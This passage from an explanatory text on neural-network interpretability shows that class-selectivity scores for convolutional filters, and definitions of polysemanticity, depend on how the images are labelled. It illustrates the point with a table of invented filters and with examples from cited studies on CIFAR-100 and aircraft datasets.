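Filter C's Fisher ratio showed that it becomes class-selective once each subclass has its own label. The table gives the invented filters' scores with two labels and with four.

| Filter | Variance due to class, two labels | Variance due to class, four labels | Index, two labels | Index, four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 94% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| B | 31% | 92% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
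| C | 0% | 94% | 0 | 0.42 |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If only the dogs get new labels, class accounts for 47% of filter C's variance, because C still separates sedans from trucks within the "car" class. With four labels, filter A's index falls because A now responds equally to two classes, but the share of its variance that class accounts for does not fall. Filter B then becomes the most class-selective filter by the index.

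Splitting a class can only move variance from within classes to between them. If every image had its own label, class would account for all the variance of every filter, including D. Variance-based scores can therefore be compared only when they use the same classes, or at least when each is reported with a chance baseline.

Splitting the dogs into two groups at random would hardly change the scores based on variance, because the groups would have almost the same mean response in every filter. Finer labels raise these scores substantially only when they match a real difference in the filter's responses, so the categories aren't arbitrary. But the scores still depend on the labels, so a claim that a filter is class-selective should name the classes.

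Changing only the scoring labels can also change a filter's category, even though its weights stay the same. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's rocket filter discriminated within a class in a network trained on 20 superclasses, but it would be class-selective if scored with CIFAR-100's 100 original labels. A network trained on those 100 labels might learn different filters altogether.

The aircraft photographs are labelled by manufacturer, family and variant, and the study used the family labels. With manufacturer labels, the features for the Boeing 737 and the Boeing 747 would each be selective for the class "Boeing" and separate its members, so they would fall in the "both" category. With variant labels, the 737 feature might respond to several classes.

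Definitions of polysemanticity can also depend on labels. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does, since a channel becomes a candidate only if it matters for at least two classes. A channel that detects both storefronts and rows of produce could be missed if the dataset labels both "grocery store", but could become a candidate if the dataset labels them separately.
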